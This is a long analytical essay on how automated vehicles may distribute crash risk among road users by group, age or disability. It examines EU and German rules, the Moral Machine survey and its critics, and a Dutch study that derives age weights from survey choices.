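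Bonnefon and colleagues set three conditions for giving a group extra protection. The car must be able to detect and respond to the group accurately and reliably, the group's ratio must be high, and the extra protection must not raise the total harm to any other category of road user above its current baseline. They also want public debate about such measures.

Cycling is an activity rather than a personal characteristic, but the experts' other examples include young children, wheelchair users and visually impaired people, so the recommendation also covers age and disability. The experts give different reasons for different groups. Cyclists get more room because too many of them die, children because their movements are hard to predict, and visually impaired people because they may not notice a quiet electric car. A planner that estimated the chance of a collision correctly would slow down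 for a child or a visually impaired pedestrian even if it were not designed to promote equality. The extra care is easier to defend in those two cases because the reason for it applies to the particular person at the kerb. A cyclist gets more room because cyclists as a group have a ratio of 2.5, even if that cyclist is riding carefully on an empty road.

The ratio also depends on the unit of exposure. Suppose cyclists average 15 km/h and everyone else 45. Cyclists' 4 per cent of the hours would then be only 1.4 per cent of the distance, and their ratio would rise from 2.5 to 7.3. Both figures are correct, but a regulator deciding which group needs help most could get a different answer from each. The ratio does not show who caused the harm, either. Motorcyclists would probably have a very high ratio, partly because some of them ride too fast.

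Proving that no other group is worse off will be even harder, because fatal crashes are rare, few automated cars are on the road, and many crashes go unreported. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that conclusive statistics on deaths and injuries may take decades. A manufacturer who wanted to show that giving cyclists more room does not endanger motorcyclists would have to rely for years on indirect evidence, such as near-collisions.

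### What car occupants could lose

Suppose 200 people die on a region's roads each year, of whom 100 are car occupants, 20 are cyclists and 80 are other road users. Cyclists account for 4 per cent of road use throughout. Automation cuts occupant deaths to 40 but reduces cyclist deaths much less. Manufacturers then program their cars to give cyclists extra space, which brings the cars closer to oncoming traffic and raises occupant deaths to 50. The last two rows of the table are based on different assumptions about how many cyclists the extra space saves.

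| | Car occupants | Cyclists | Others | All deaths | Cyclists' ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 20 | 80 | 200 | 2.5 |
| Automation alone | 40 | 18 | 72 | 130 | 3.5 |
| Extra space saves 12 cyclists | 50 | 6 | 72 | 128 | 1.2 |
| Extra space saves 8 cyclists | 50 | 10 | 72 | 132 | 1.9 |

Automation alone reduces cyclist deaths but worsens the cyclists' ratio, because car occupants benefit much more. Extra space lowers the ratio under either assumption. It also meets the baseline condition, since 50 occupant deaths is half the original 100, but ten more occupants die than if the manufacturers had not changed the spacing.

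The baseline condition becomes more permissive as the technology improves. If automation cut occupant deaths to 10, manufacturers could add 90 deaths before they reached the old total. A regulator could prevent this by updating the baseline as cars become safer, but then the ceiling in the example would fall to 40, and any measure that caused even one more occupant death would fail. Bonnefon and colleagues do not say whether the baseline should move. Their first recommendation is that automated cars must not leave any category of road user worse off than under conventional driving, which suggests that they had a fixed baseline in mind.

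The condition also protects categories of road users rather than individuals. The total number of deaths among car occupants could stay the same even if older occupants, who are more likely to die in a given crash, died more often and younger ones less often.

### Does the policy value cyclists more?

The experts deny that extra room for cyclists amounts to "giving greater value" to their safety. In their view, it corrects an inequality that results partly from the way people drive now. The table can be used to test this claim. If the extra space saves 12 cyclists but ten more occupants die, a planner that counted every death equally would choose it. If it saves only eight cyclists and ten more occupants still die, total deaths rise by two. A planner that considered only deaths would then choose the extra space only if it counted a cyclist's death at least 1.25 times as much as an occupant's.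 Both cases satisfy the experts' conditions, because none of those conditions requires total deaths to fall.

The experts could reply that caring about equality is different from ranking people by worth. Someone who gives the last blanket to the coldest person in the room does not think that person's life is more valuable. A value weight for cyclists would also be permanent, whereas the reason for giving them extra space would disappear once their ratio fell to 1. The same reason would favour motorists if they ever had the highest ratio. Many people both cycle and drive, so they would gain on some journeys what they lost on others.

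This is a good reply, but the developer still has to put a distance or a penalty into the software, and the car behaves the same way whatever the motive was. The motive hardly matters in law for cyclists, because discrimination law does not usually protect people's choice of vehicle. If the treatment depends on age, an operator in Britain might still have to justify it as proportionate. The argument that people gain on one journey and lose on another is also weaker for blind people, who cannot drive. In their case, the better argument is that disabled people sometimes need different treatment to be equally safe.

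### Dilemmas as the limit of ordinary driving

Recommendation 6 applies the same approach to dilemma situations. Bonnefon and colleagues give two reasons for not prescribing the right outcome of each dilemma. First, letting a car actively decide to hit one specific individual may be unlawful, and would conflict with human dignity and the principle of doing no harm. Second, the software's predictions about each option may be very uncertain, and it is hard to identify the moment at which managing risk turns into choosing a victim. The experts therefore treat a dilemma as the limit case of ordinary risk management. They accept the car's behaviour by default if it complied with the report's main ethical and legal principles throughout the sequence that led to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. They take this position partly because manufacturers need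 some confidence before they put cars on the road.

This recommendation directs attention to the seconds before the crash, when the car could still have prevented it. If a car passed a school too fast, the manufacturer could not excuse it by pointing out that it had only bad options left at the end. But the recommendation also means that how designers distribute risk in ordinary driving will influence who gets hurt in an emergency.

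Suppose a car drives down a narrow street with a child on the pavement to its right and an adult cyclist to its left, and has 2.4 metres of free space to divide between them. An even split would give each 1.2 metres, but the car's designers favour children, so it leaves 1.5 metres on the child's side and 0.9 on the cyclist's. A tyre bursts, and the car veers one metre to the left and hits the cyclist, whom it would have missed with an even split. Germany's ban in section 1e does not apply, even though the cyclist got less room because the other person was a child. Neither person was in unavoidable danger when the software chose the car's position, and the software made no choice between them after the tyre burst.

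A developer might instead create the extra room by weighting harm to children at 1.5 in the planner's score. Unless the weight is switched off, it will still apply when a child runs into the road, and the car may swerve into an adult for the reason that section 1e forbids. A minimum distance that stops applying once a collision is unavoidable would solve this, but the software would then have to detect that moment, which the experts consider hard to identify.

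Recommendation 6 therefore allows in routine driving some of what Germany excludes in emergencies. This seems tolerable in the burst-tyre case, because moving 30 centimetres adds very little to the cyclist's risk on an average day, and German drivers already owe children extra care. Applying the same weight in an emergency is much harder to accept. The experts write that following their principles of risk distribution "should ensure" that a car respects basic ethical and legal principles, but nothing in the method guarantees it. They also count the ban on using age and gender in crash-avoidance software among the important principles that earlier groups set. Lower speed avoids most of the conflict, and the experts call reduced speed and preventive manoeuvres the best solution.

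### The binding EU rule

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of vehicle in the EU, a national authority must approve it against common technical requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains those requirements for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, and automated valet parking. Annex II contains three provisions on emergencies:

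- Point 2.1.1.1 forbids the system to provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" when it faces an unavoidable alternative risk to human life.
- Point 2.1.1.2 forbids it to subordinate the protection of people outside the vehicle to that of the people inside.
- Point 2.1.2 states that the strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision should take the vulnerability of road users into account.

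The ban closely resembles the clause the German parliament had passed a year earlier. One difference is that the European text forbids any weighting, so the argument over the word "further" in the German one does not arise.

The ban and the instruction on vulnerability appear to conflict. An 80-year-old with a walking frame is more vulnerable than a 30-year-old, and a car that acted on this difference would be relying on age or disability. The two can be read as consistent, however, because EU vehicle law uses "vulnerable" mainly to describe how people travel. The parent regulation, Regulation 2019/2144 (European Union, 2019), counts pedestrians, cyclists and others who travel without protective bodywork as vulnerable road users. Annex II also gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples. On this reading, a car may take into account a cyclist's lack of protective bodywork but not her age.

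In Germany a developer can argue that predicting an injury is different from valuing a person. The EU's phrase "any weighting" makes that argument harder, at least where the car must endanger one life or another. Before that point the developer has more freedom, because the ban does not yet apply and the instruction on vulnerability covers avoiding collisions as well as mitigating them. If the two provisions conflicted, the ban would probably prevail, since it uses "shall not" while the instruction uses only "should".

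It is unclear whether using a wheelchair counts as a personal characteristic, and no court has yet had to decide. Annex II lists wheelchair users, alongside motorcycles and bicycles, among the road users a system may have to detect, which suggests that the Commission thought of a wheelchair as a way of travelling. But for most users, a wheelchair also reveals a disability. Giving wheelchair users more room in ordinary traffic would be consistent with the regulation either way. Swerving away from a wheelchair user and into a pedestrian would be lawful only if using a wheelchair did not count as a personal characteristic.

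The rule on people inside and outside the car forbids a manufacturer to rank its passengers above pedestrians, but does not forbid it to rank pedestrians above passengers. Of the three settings that Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated, a planner that counted only the risk to its own car would break the rule, while one that counted only the risk to others would not. The rule therefore allows a car to give cyclists extra space at some risk to its occupants.

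To be approved under the regulation, a vehicle must also comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. In Germany, those rules include the duty of care in section 3(2a), so European approval, much like German law, combines a ban on weighting in emergencies with extra care beforehand. This makes a conflict between German and European requirements less likely, and member states in any case keep the right to regulate how fully automated vehicles operate in traffic.

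### Gaps in the European rule

The regulation requires manufacturers to show that their vehicles are free of unreasonable risk, which it defines as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. The word "overall" seems to allow gains for one group to offset losses for another. If a type of car cut occupant deaths from 100 to 40 but raised cyclist deaths from 20 to 30, total deaths would fall from 120 to 70, so the car would appear to pass. But it would fail the experts' first recommendation, which allows no category of road user to become less safe. An approval authority that wanted to protect cyclists could still use the requirements on safe distances and on anticipating the movements of vulnerable road users, but those do not require it to compare harm between groups.

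The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that most of the draft regulation's tests examined how an automated vehicle behaves towards other vehicles, which it considered insufficient for cars that would drive in towns. This also matters for Recommendation 5, because nobody can require a car to treat cyclists differently without first testing whether it detects them reliably.

The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left Annex II, including the ban, unchanged and added detailed requirements for valet parking. A parking car may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. The manufacturer specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and bases the car's safety distance on that size. This limit could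 exclude people by age without mentioning age. If the manufacturer set it at the height of a ten-year-old, the system might not detect a toddler. The duty to avoid all collisions should prevent this if the approval authority tests the car with a small enough dummy.

For now, the European rules apply to few vehicles. The scheme for driverless cars has limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year across the EU, and the 2026 amendment lifted this limit only for valet parking.

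### UN rules

The EU regulation does not cover Level 3 cars, which still need a driver ready to take over, so its ban in Annex II does not apply to them. The German ban does not apply to them either. EU law relies instead on UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which allows a car to brake hard in an emergency or, where appropriate, take evasive action. That regulation was designed for motorway-like roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so the vulnerable people these cars meet will mostly be motorcyclists, road workers and people who have got out of a broken-down vehicle.

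On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted broader international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet binding under the 1958 treaty through which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July that they had six months to object. The draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

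The new regulation covers cars, buses and lorries, and relies less on fixed tests than older vehicle rules do. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it gives more importance to the manufacturer's safety management, to monitoring of vehicles in use and to a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. This could make unequal treatment easier or harder to find. A fixed test with a dummy cyclist shows whether the car stops, but not what the planner would have done with two people in front of it. A safety case could include that analysis, broken down by type of road user. But the manufacturer writes the safety case, and an average over all road users can hide differences between types unless the authority asks for separate figures.

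### The Charter of Fundamental Rights

Bonnefon and colleagues base their recommendations on the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the treaties. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on any ground, including sex, race, colour, disability and age. Articles 24 to 26 also provide reasons for treating some people differently. Article 24 gives children a right to the protection and care they need, and makes their best interests a primary consideration in actions that concern them. Article 25 recognises older people's right to a life of dignity and independence. Article 26 recognises disabled people's right to benefit from measures that support their independence and participation in community life.

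Article 24 of the Charter makes children's best interests a primary consideration, which could support an argument that cars should favour children in an emergency. But that consideration is not overriding, and adults have a right to life under Article 2. The Charter also allows limits on rights only if they are proportionate. Slowing down near a school should easily meet that test, since it serves an aim that Article 24 supports. Steering at an adult to spare a child would be much harder to justify because it could kill the adult. Articles 24 to 26 do not clearly require the emergency weighting that Annex II forbids, though no court has ruled on the point.

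The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. It therefore applied to the Commission when it drafted the vehicle rules, and it applies to national authorities when they approve cars under those rules. Its effect on private companies is more limited. In *Egenberger* (2018), the European Court of Justice let a job applicant rely on Article 21 against a private employer, but her complaint concerned religion at work, which an EU directive already covered. A pedestrian who complained of a carmaker's treatment of older people would first have to show that EU law governed the dispute. The ban in Annex II might provide that connection, but the pedestrian would have less EU law to rely on outside emergencies.

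### Age and disability outside work

Bonnefon and colleagues ask manufacturers to comply with EU non-discrimination law "where it applies", but it mostly does not apply to age and disability on the street. The New European's *The Withdrawal of the Equal Treatment Directive* describes two main laws. The Racial Equality Directive applies at work and in other areas, including goods and services. The Employment Equality Directive covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. A separate directive covers sex equality in goods and services, including insurance. None of these directives would prohibit a driverless taxi company from refusing to carry anyone over 80, although national law might.

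The European Commission proposed to close this gap in July 2008. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025), the directive would extend protection on all four grounds beyond employment. It would help a taxi passenger more than a pedestrian because it covers access to goods and services, and a pedestrian crossing the road is not the taxi company's customer. A court could interpret "services" broadly enough to include how a taxi treats the people it drives past, but that would stretch the term considerably.

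The proposal needs the agreement of every member state, which it has never had. The European Commission planned to withdraw it in 2025, but after the European Parliament and most governments supported it, the Commission told ministers that it would keep the proposal and had made it a priority for 2026. Czechia, Germany and Italy still opposed the compromise text by then, as ILGA-Europe's *EU Commission reverses course on anti-discrimination directive* reported. Germany was holding up general protection against age and disability discrimination even though its own traffic law forbade cars to weigh lives by age or disability. The Danish government, which chaired the Council in late 2025, could not produce a new compromise before ministers met in December.

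In November 2025, the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS, 2025) discussed "enhanced cooperation" as a way forward. Under this procedure, nine or more member states can adopt a law among themselves when the others refuse. Such a law would not bind Germany, Italy or Czechia if they stayed out.

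## The Moral Machine survey and what public preferences can justify

German and European rules forbid a driverless car from weighing lives by age or sex in an emergency, but the largest survey on the subject seems to show that most people would like it to do so. In June 2016 a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a website called the Moral Machine, which asked visitors whom a car should kill when its brakes fail and it cannot spare everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The survey made weighting people by their characteristics a familiar idea, and researchers have since put similar dilemmas to language models. A carmaker or government that wanted to rely on the results would have to show that the answers reflect a real preference for such weighting,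 and then persuade a court that public preference can help justify it.

### Thirteen accidents with two outcomes

A session had 13 accidents. For each one, the visitor saw a picture of the car staying on course and another of it swerving, and clicked on the outcome they judged better. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. The 20 characters included a boy, an elderly woman, an athlete, a homeless person and a dog. The site varied nine factors: whether the car stayed on course or swerved, whether it hit passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and the victims' number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status. It left out race, religion and disability. Visitors knew exactly who everyone was and that everyone hit would die, information no real car could have. They could not answer that age or sex should make no difference.

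For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over the remaining factors. For age the difference was 0.49. The site always tested age by setting a younger group against an older one, so the two rates add up to 1, and visitors spared the younger group about 75 per cent of the time and the older group about 25 per cent. The figure counts choices and does not measure how strongly anyone felt. Someone who slightly prefers to save the child clicks on the same picture as someone who finds the alternative unthinkable. So 0.49 is not a value weight, although a later Dutch experiment tried to derive weights from choices of this kind.

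The preference for the young was the third strongest, after the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. Social status, which the analysis measured by comparing executives with homeless people, came fifth of the nine factors, and sex came seventh. The article describes both effects as weaker but clear. Both varied a good deal between countries, with the difference in favour of high status ranging from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 and the difference in favour of women from around zero to 0.3.

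These effect sizes depend partly on the survey's design. The main analysis left out scenarios with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men. In the article's supplement, Awad and colleagues estimate that giving these scenarios equal representation would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species, because a man who faces another man has an even chance of being spared. The order of the preferences is more useful to a policymaker than their exact sizes.

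The visitors also selected themselves. About 70 per cent were men, and most were college-educated people in their twenties and thirties. When the team reweighted the American answers to match census data, the strongest preferences hardly changed. But reweighting works only if, for example, retired women who chose to play an online game about car crashes have the same preferences as retired women who never would.

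### Three clusters of countries

The team grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also favoured women and fit people unusually strongly. The preference for people who cross the road legally was about equally strong in all three clusters.

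A manufacturer that followed public opinion would thus need different software for different countries, and some of the differences are hard to defend. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality favoured executives over homeless people more strongly. The preference for women was weaker in countries where women's survival prospects were worse, on an index that reflects female infanticide and sex-selective abortion, so a car that copied local opinion would tend to protect women less in those countries. Awad and colleagues do not claim to know the causes of these correlations.

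### What the survey's designers recommended

Awad and colleagues offer three preferences, for humans, for more lives and for the young, as possible building blocks for machine ethics, or at least as topics that policymakers must consider. They acknowledge that the preference for the young conflicts with the German commission's rule 9. They do not conclude that policymakers should let cars favour children, women, athletes or executives, and they add in the supplement that they do not suggest that cars should discriminate on any of the survey's classifications.

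"The Moral Machine Experiment" advises a government that gives children no special status to be ready to explain its reasons and to face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child. It also warns that its sample is not representative enough to settle what societies want, so people who cite it as a mandate for age weights go further than its creators did. Jean-François Bonnefon, a co-author who later joined the EU expert group, has said that the team included social status to show the limits of basing policy on such experiments.

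### An option to treat people equally

If a survey forces people to choose between saving a man and saving a woman, its results cannot show whether they would rather not choose. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this matters in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, using 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to decide which of two groups a car should be programmed to kill. The rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups' lives equally. The forced answers closely matched those of the Moral Machine. Of those forced to choose, 87.7 per cent saved women over men, but 97.9 per cent of those with the third option wanted the car to treat men and women equally.

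The contrast for social status is nearly as stark. Support for saving people of high status fell from 79.7 per cent to 12.7 per cent once respondents could choose equal treatment, according to Hölzer's (2025) review article in *Enter Technico*. The article reviews *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), in which Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair discuss the contrast. Hölzer is a doctoral candidate who works on automated driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, and writes that the views are personal. The two figures probably describe different samples, since the lower one fits a second study that Bigman and Gray ran on 843 Americans, and only the first study forced a choice. A difference in samples could hardly explain a fall of 67 points.

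In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions were based only on the situation, such as the number of people at risk and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's were also based on age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 per cent. Bigman and Gray suggest imagining that the Moral Machine had asked people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but they would not have shown that anyone wanted to share the road with cars that discriminate by race.

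The Moral Machine team, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, replied in the same journal. Their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* objects that the wording made equality attractive. Two of the three answers mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. That third answer could as accurately have described a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray's second study had used a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower with this wording. For age, it fell from 77.3 to 61.1 per cent. The team also points out that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when they clicked, and that the effect of age would have vanished if millions had done so.

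The reply includes unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After judging the accidents, 585,531 visitors used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The midpoint was the most common position for sex and fitness, but not for age, where visitors still leaned clearly towards the young. Status was the only factor on which the slider answers clearly contradicted the earlier choices. People who had spared executives over homeless people said that the car should treat the two groups alike. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices, but the lean towards the young also appeared among visitors who had moved the age slider.

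Both sides therefore agree that most people reject weighting by sex and status when they can say so, but disagree about age. A newer study deepens that disagreement. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal treatment" is too vague to program. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, a rule to ignore sex does not determine what it should do. It also needs a rule such as staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two from one accident to the next. The researchers gave 102 people dilemmas in which the third answer was always one of these rules. The table compares the share who chose to disregard each characteristic with the results of Bigman and Gray's second study.

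| Characteristic | Asked directly (2019) | Asked through a concrete rule (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% |

Once respondents had to accept a concrete rule, 58.8 per cent preferred to save the young. The sample is small and the questions differ, so the drop in the last row is imprecise, but it suggests that majority support for ignoring age depends on how researchers ask the question. Staying on course was the most popular of the three rules, at 76.1 per cent, probably because nobody then has to decide to kill a particular person.

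### A dispute over saving the larger group

Paulo and Kirchmair suggest that the most important finding of their book may be that most people think it right to protect the larger group. They report that in Bigman and Gray's second study, 81.6 per cent still wanted to save as many lives as possible and only 17.9 per cent preferred equal treatment. Hölzer contends that they reversed the figures, and that a table in the study's supplement gives 81.6 per cent for equal treatment. If Hölzer is right, public opinion would be against deciding by the number of lives as well as against weighting people by personal characteristics.

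The published exchange, however, strongly supports Paulo and Kirchmair's version, which is very probably correct. Bigman and Gray write that their second study departed substantially from the first only on whether to spare people who obey the law. According to Awad and colleagues, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question in the first study except whether to save many rather than few. Equal treatment must therefore have received less than half of the votes on that question. A result of 81.6 per cent in the second study would have been a rise of more than 30 points, which Bigman and Gray could hardly have overlooked. Hölzer also treats the second study as the one that introduced the equality option, although the first already offered it.

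### Human rights as a tie-breaker

Paulo and Kirchmair want public opinion to inform policy without settling it. They build on collective reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed for controversial new technologies. In John Rawls's older idea of reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. In the collective version, the judgements come from surveys and the principles from established moral theories.

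The method first discards biased surveys, such as those that gave respondents no chance to choose equal treatment. It then compares the remaining preferences with the theories. A policy has more support the better it matches both. Paulo and Kirchmair add a step that uses human rights to decide cases in which the comparison gives no clear answer. They reason that human rights record a long-standing international agreement on fundamental values, which societies reached only after much conflict.

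Public opinion is unclear on whether a self-driving car should consider age when allocating harm. The Moral Machine survey found a strong preference for sparing the young, but 61.1 per cent of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study chose equal treatment. Ethical theories also conflict. Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features, while a utilitarian would favour younger people because they have more life ahead of them. The right to equality then decides the question. Since most jurisdictions prohibit age discrimination, the car must disregard age.

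This result holds under the newer survey too, because the theories would still conflict if a majority of 58.8 per cent favoured the young. The last step is weaker than it looks, because British and German law both make unequal treatment by age easier to justify than unequal treatment by sex or race. A right that permits justified exceptions cannot break a tie until someone has decided whether the case at hand is an exception. In Germany, section 1e of the Road Traffic Act settles that question for dilemmas, but it does so through a statute rather than a human right.

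Hölzer also objects that the method does not specify how much a large majority counts against a plausible theory, so it risks adding the two up instead of adjusting each to the other. Hölzer adds that using human rights as the tie-breaker may count the same argument twice, since Kantian ethics already forbids distinctions by personal features, and that human rights can exclude a policy without identifying the right one. If staying on course and choosing at random both respect equality, human rights do not favour either. Paulo and Kirchmair suggest relying on regional human rights where the surveys are regional, but Hölzer replies that countries that have ratified the same treaties may interpret and apply them very differently.

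Hölzer mainly objects that the book leaves out the engineer's perspective. Current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, sex or social status, and do not always count people correctly, so the survey assumes knowledge that no current car has. The objection has force, but it may weaken if detection improves, and software can already respond to cues such as height without recording age. Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default instead of swerving, because a swerve adds risks that the system cannot predict. UN Regulation 157 already favors braking for Level 3 cars. It allows a swerve only if that is at least as safe as braking, hits nobody in the new path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard.

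A braking default would also suit a carmaker, which would have less to program and less to defend in court. Hölzer's employment is a reason to check this argument closely, but the argument is fairly sound. Respondents in Paulo and colleagues' study also preferred a car that stays on course, and braking requires no information about the people in front of the car.

### Can a majority's preference be a legitimate aim?

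Paulo and Kirchmair's method uses human rights to settle questions that public opinion and moral theory do not. But a court applies human rights even when there is a large and clear majority. If the Equality Act applied to a weight for sex, the operator could not justify the weight at all, however large the majority in favour of it. Public preference could matter only where the proportionality test applies, as it does to age and to indirect discrimination, and the operator would have to present it as a legitimate aim.

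Customer preference is no defence under Lord Goff's reasoning in the Birmingham schools case, and other courts have rejected it even when a survey supported it. Pan Am hired only women as cabin attendants and defended this partly with evidence that most passengers preferred them. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), a US federal appeals court ruled for a man the airline had turned away. It held that customer preference could count only if the airline could not otherwise do its main job of carrying passengers safely.

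The British government defended its ban on gay people in the armed forces with a survey of service personnel. In *Smith and Grady v United Kingdom* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that military effectiveness was a legitimate aim, but held that a majority's hostility towards a minority could not by itself justify the ban, any more than hostility towards people of another race could. The European Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Bougnaoui* (2017), where a customer had objected to a software engineer's headscarf. It held that the customer's wishes were not a genuine requirement of the job.

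None of these cases concerned risks to life, and a carmaker would stress another difference, which is that people who would save a child before a pensioner are not usually hostile to pensioners. Most of them are probably thinking of the years the child would lose. But then the carmaker has to defend lost years, on the merits, as a reason for the weight. A survey can show that many people share that reason, but this does not make it proportionate to steer a car at someone who is 75.

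It also matters who the defendant is. In *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes* (2012), a case about compulsory retirement, the UK Supreme Court held that direct age discrimination at work needs an aim in the public interest. An employer's own reasons, such as cutting costs or becoming more competitive, are not enough. If courts applied this approach to cars, a manufacturer could not rely on its buyers' wishes, but a parliament that had debated the question would be in a stronger position.

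### Where public support still matters

The best argument for listening to the public is that doing so could reduce road deaths. Awad and colleagues point out that a well-designed ethical policy is useless if it makes people refuse driverless cars. Suppose these cars would cut a country's annual road deaths from 1,000 to 400 if everyone used them, but a fifth of drivers stay away because the cars do not favour children. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, 120 more people die each year than under full adoption, which is probably far more than the number of dilemmas in which a weight for age would change the outcome. This argument has the plainly legitimate aim of saving lives, and it uses public preference only to predict how people will behave.

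The operator would still have to prove that fact. Bigman and Gray's third study suggests the opposite, since nine in ten respondents preferred the car that ignores personal features, although they were answering a survey rather than buying a car. The same argument would also support weighting people by race if enough drivers refused to buy cars that protected an ethnic minority equally.

Democratic support is a stronger justification when it comes through legislation. Courts often give an elected parliament more latitude on contested social questions than they give a company, partly because a bill has to go through debate and constitutional scrutiny. In Germany this argument supports the ban, since parliament chose to forbid weighting by personal characteristics. Public opinion can also guide the choices that discrimination law leaves open, such as whether to consider the number of people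 at risk and when to swerve. For example, a survey could measure how much lower people think the risk on another path should be before a car leaves its lane, which section 1e does not settle.

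## Turning survey answers into weights: a Dutch experiment with age

The Moral Machine survey measured how often people spared the young, but a car's software would also need a number for how much more a young person's injury should count. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate such numbers from the choices of people on a Dutch university campus. The result, which they call an ethical goal function, scores each action open to a car partly on the victim's age. They present it as a proof of concept, but it is specific enough for a reader to work out whom a car would hit and whether the law would allow it.

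### How the survey worked

The researchers recruited 89 people, 78 per cent of them students, and excluded two who failed attention checks. Of those recruited, 98 per cent were under 35 and nobody was over 54. TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, funded the study and employs some of the researchers.

Each participant made 24 choices in an online questionnaire. Each time, a written table described two actions the car could take, and the participant picked one or, in only 3.4 per cent of cases, rejected both. The actions differed in six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the legality of the car's manoeuvre, environmental damage, and fair innings. Fair innings is the view that someone who has not yet lived a full lifespan has a stronger claim to be saved. The questionnaire divided this attribute into four levels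 (a child, and adults aged 20 to 49, 50 to 70, and 80 or over), which left out people aged 71 to 79.

In this method, called a discrete choice experiment, researchers infer what matters to people from their choices, because people often struggle to state their preferences. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that the choices are hypothetical, and that participants who find them too complicated may use a simple shortcut, which then appears in the model as a preference.

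In some scenarios both actions led to severe injury or death, and in the others both led to minor injury or none, so respondents never had to compare a severe outcome with a minor one. The researchers expected that physical harm would otherwise outweigh every other factor. They collected 837 choices about severe harm, from only 12 scenarios, and 1,251 choices about minor harm, from 18.

### From choices to scores

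The team analysed the answers with a multinomial logit model. The model gives each level of each attribute a number, called a coefficient, and adds up an action's coefficients to get its score. It then converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a participant picks action A over action B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. A computer finds the coefficients that make the participants' choices most probable.

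The ethical goal function applies these scores only after a simpler rule. The car first sorts each action into a low-harm group (no injury or a minor one) or a high-harm group (severe injury or death). If the two actions fall in different groups, the car takes the low-harm one, whatever the victims' ages. It would break a child's finger to spare an 85-year-old a severe injury. The team based this rule on a pilot study, since the main survey did not test it. If both actions are in the same group, the car adds up the coefficients and takes the action with the higher score. It uses one set of coefficients for severe harm and another for minor harm.

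The table shows the model's age coefficients and how often they predict that participants would harm a person of 80 or over instead, if everything else is equal.

| Age of the person harmed | Coefficient, severe harm | Would harm the oldest person instead | Coefficient, minor harm | Would harm the oldest person instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or over | 0 | – | −0.48 | – |
| 50 to 70 | −0.33 | 58% | −0.29 | 45% |
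| 20 to 49 | −1.77 | 85% | −0.63 | 54% |
| Child | −1.30 | 79% | −0.80 | 58% |

### Whom the car would hit

Suppose a car must severely injure either an 82-year-old or a 35-year-old, and the two actions are otherwise identical. Harming the older person scores 0 and harming the younger one scores −1.77. The model predicts that participants would choose to harm the older person about 85 per cent of the time. But the car always chooses the action with the higher score, so it harms the older person every time, even though participants would be expected to choose otherwise in about 15 per cent of cases.

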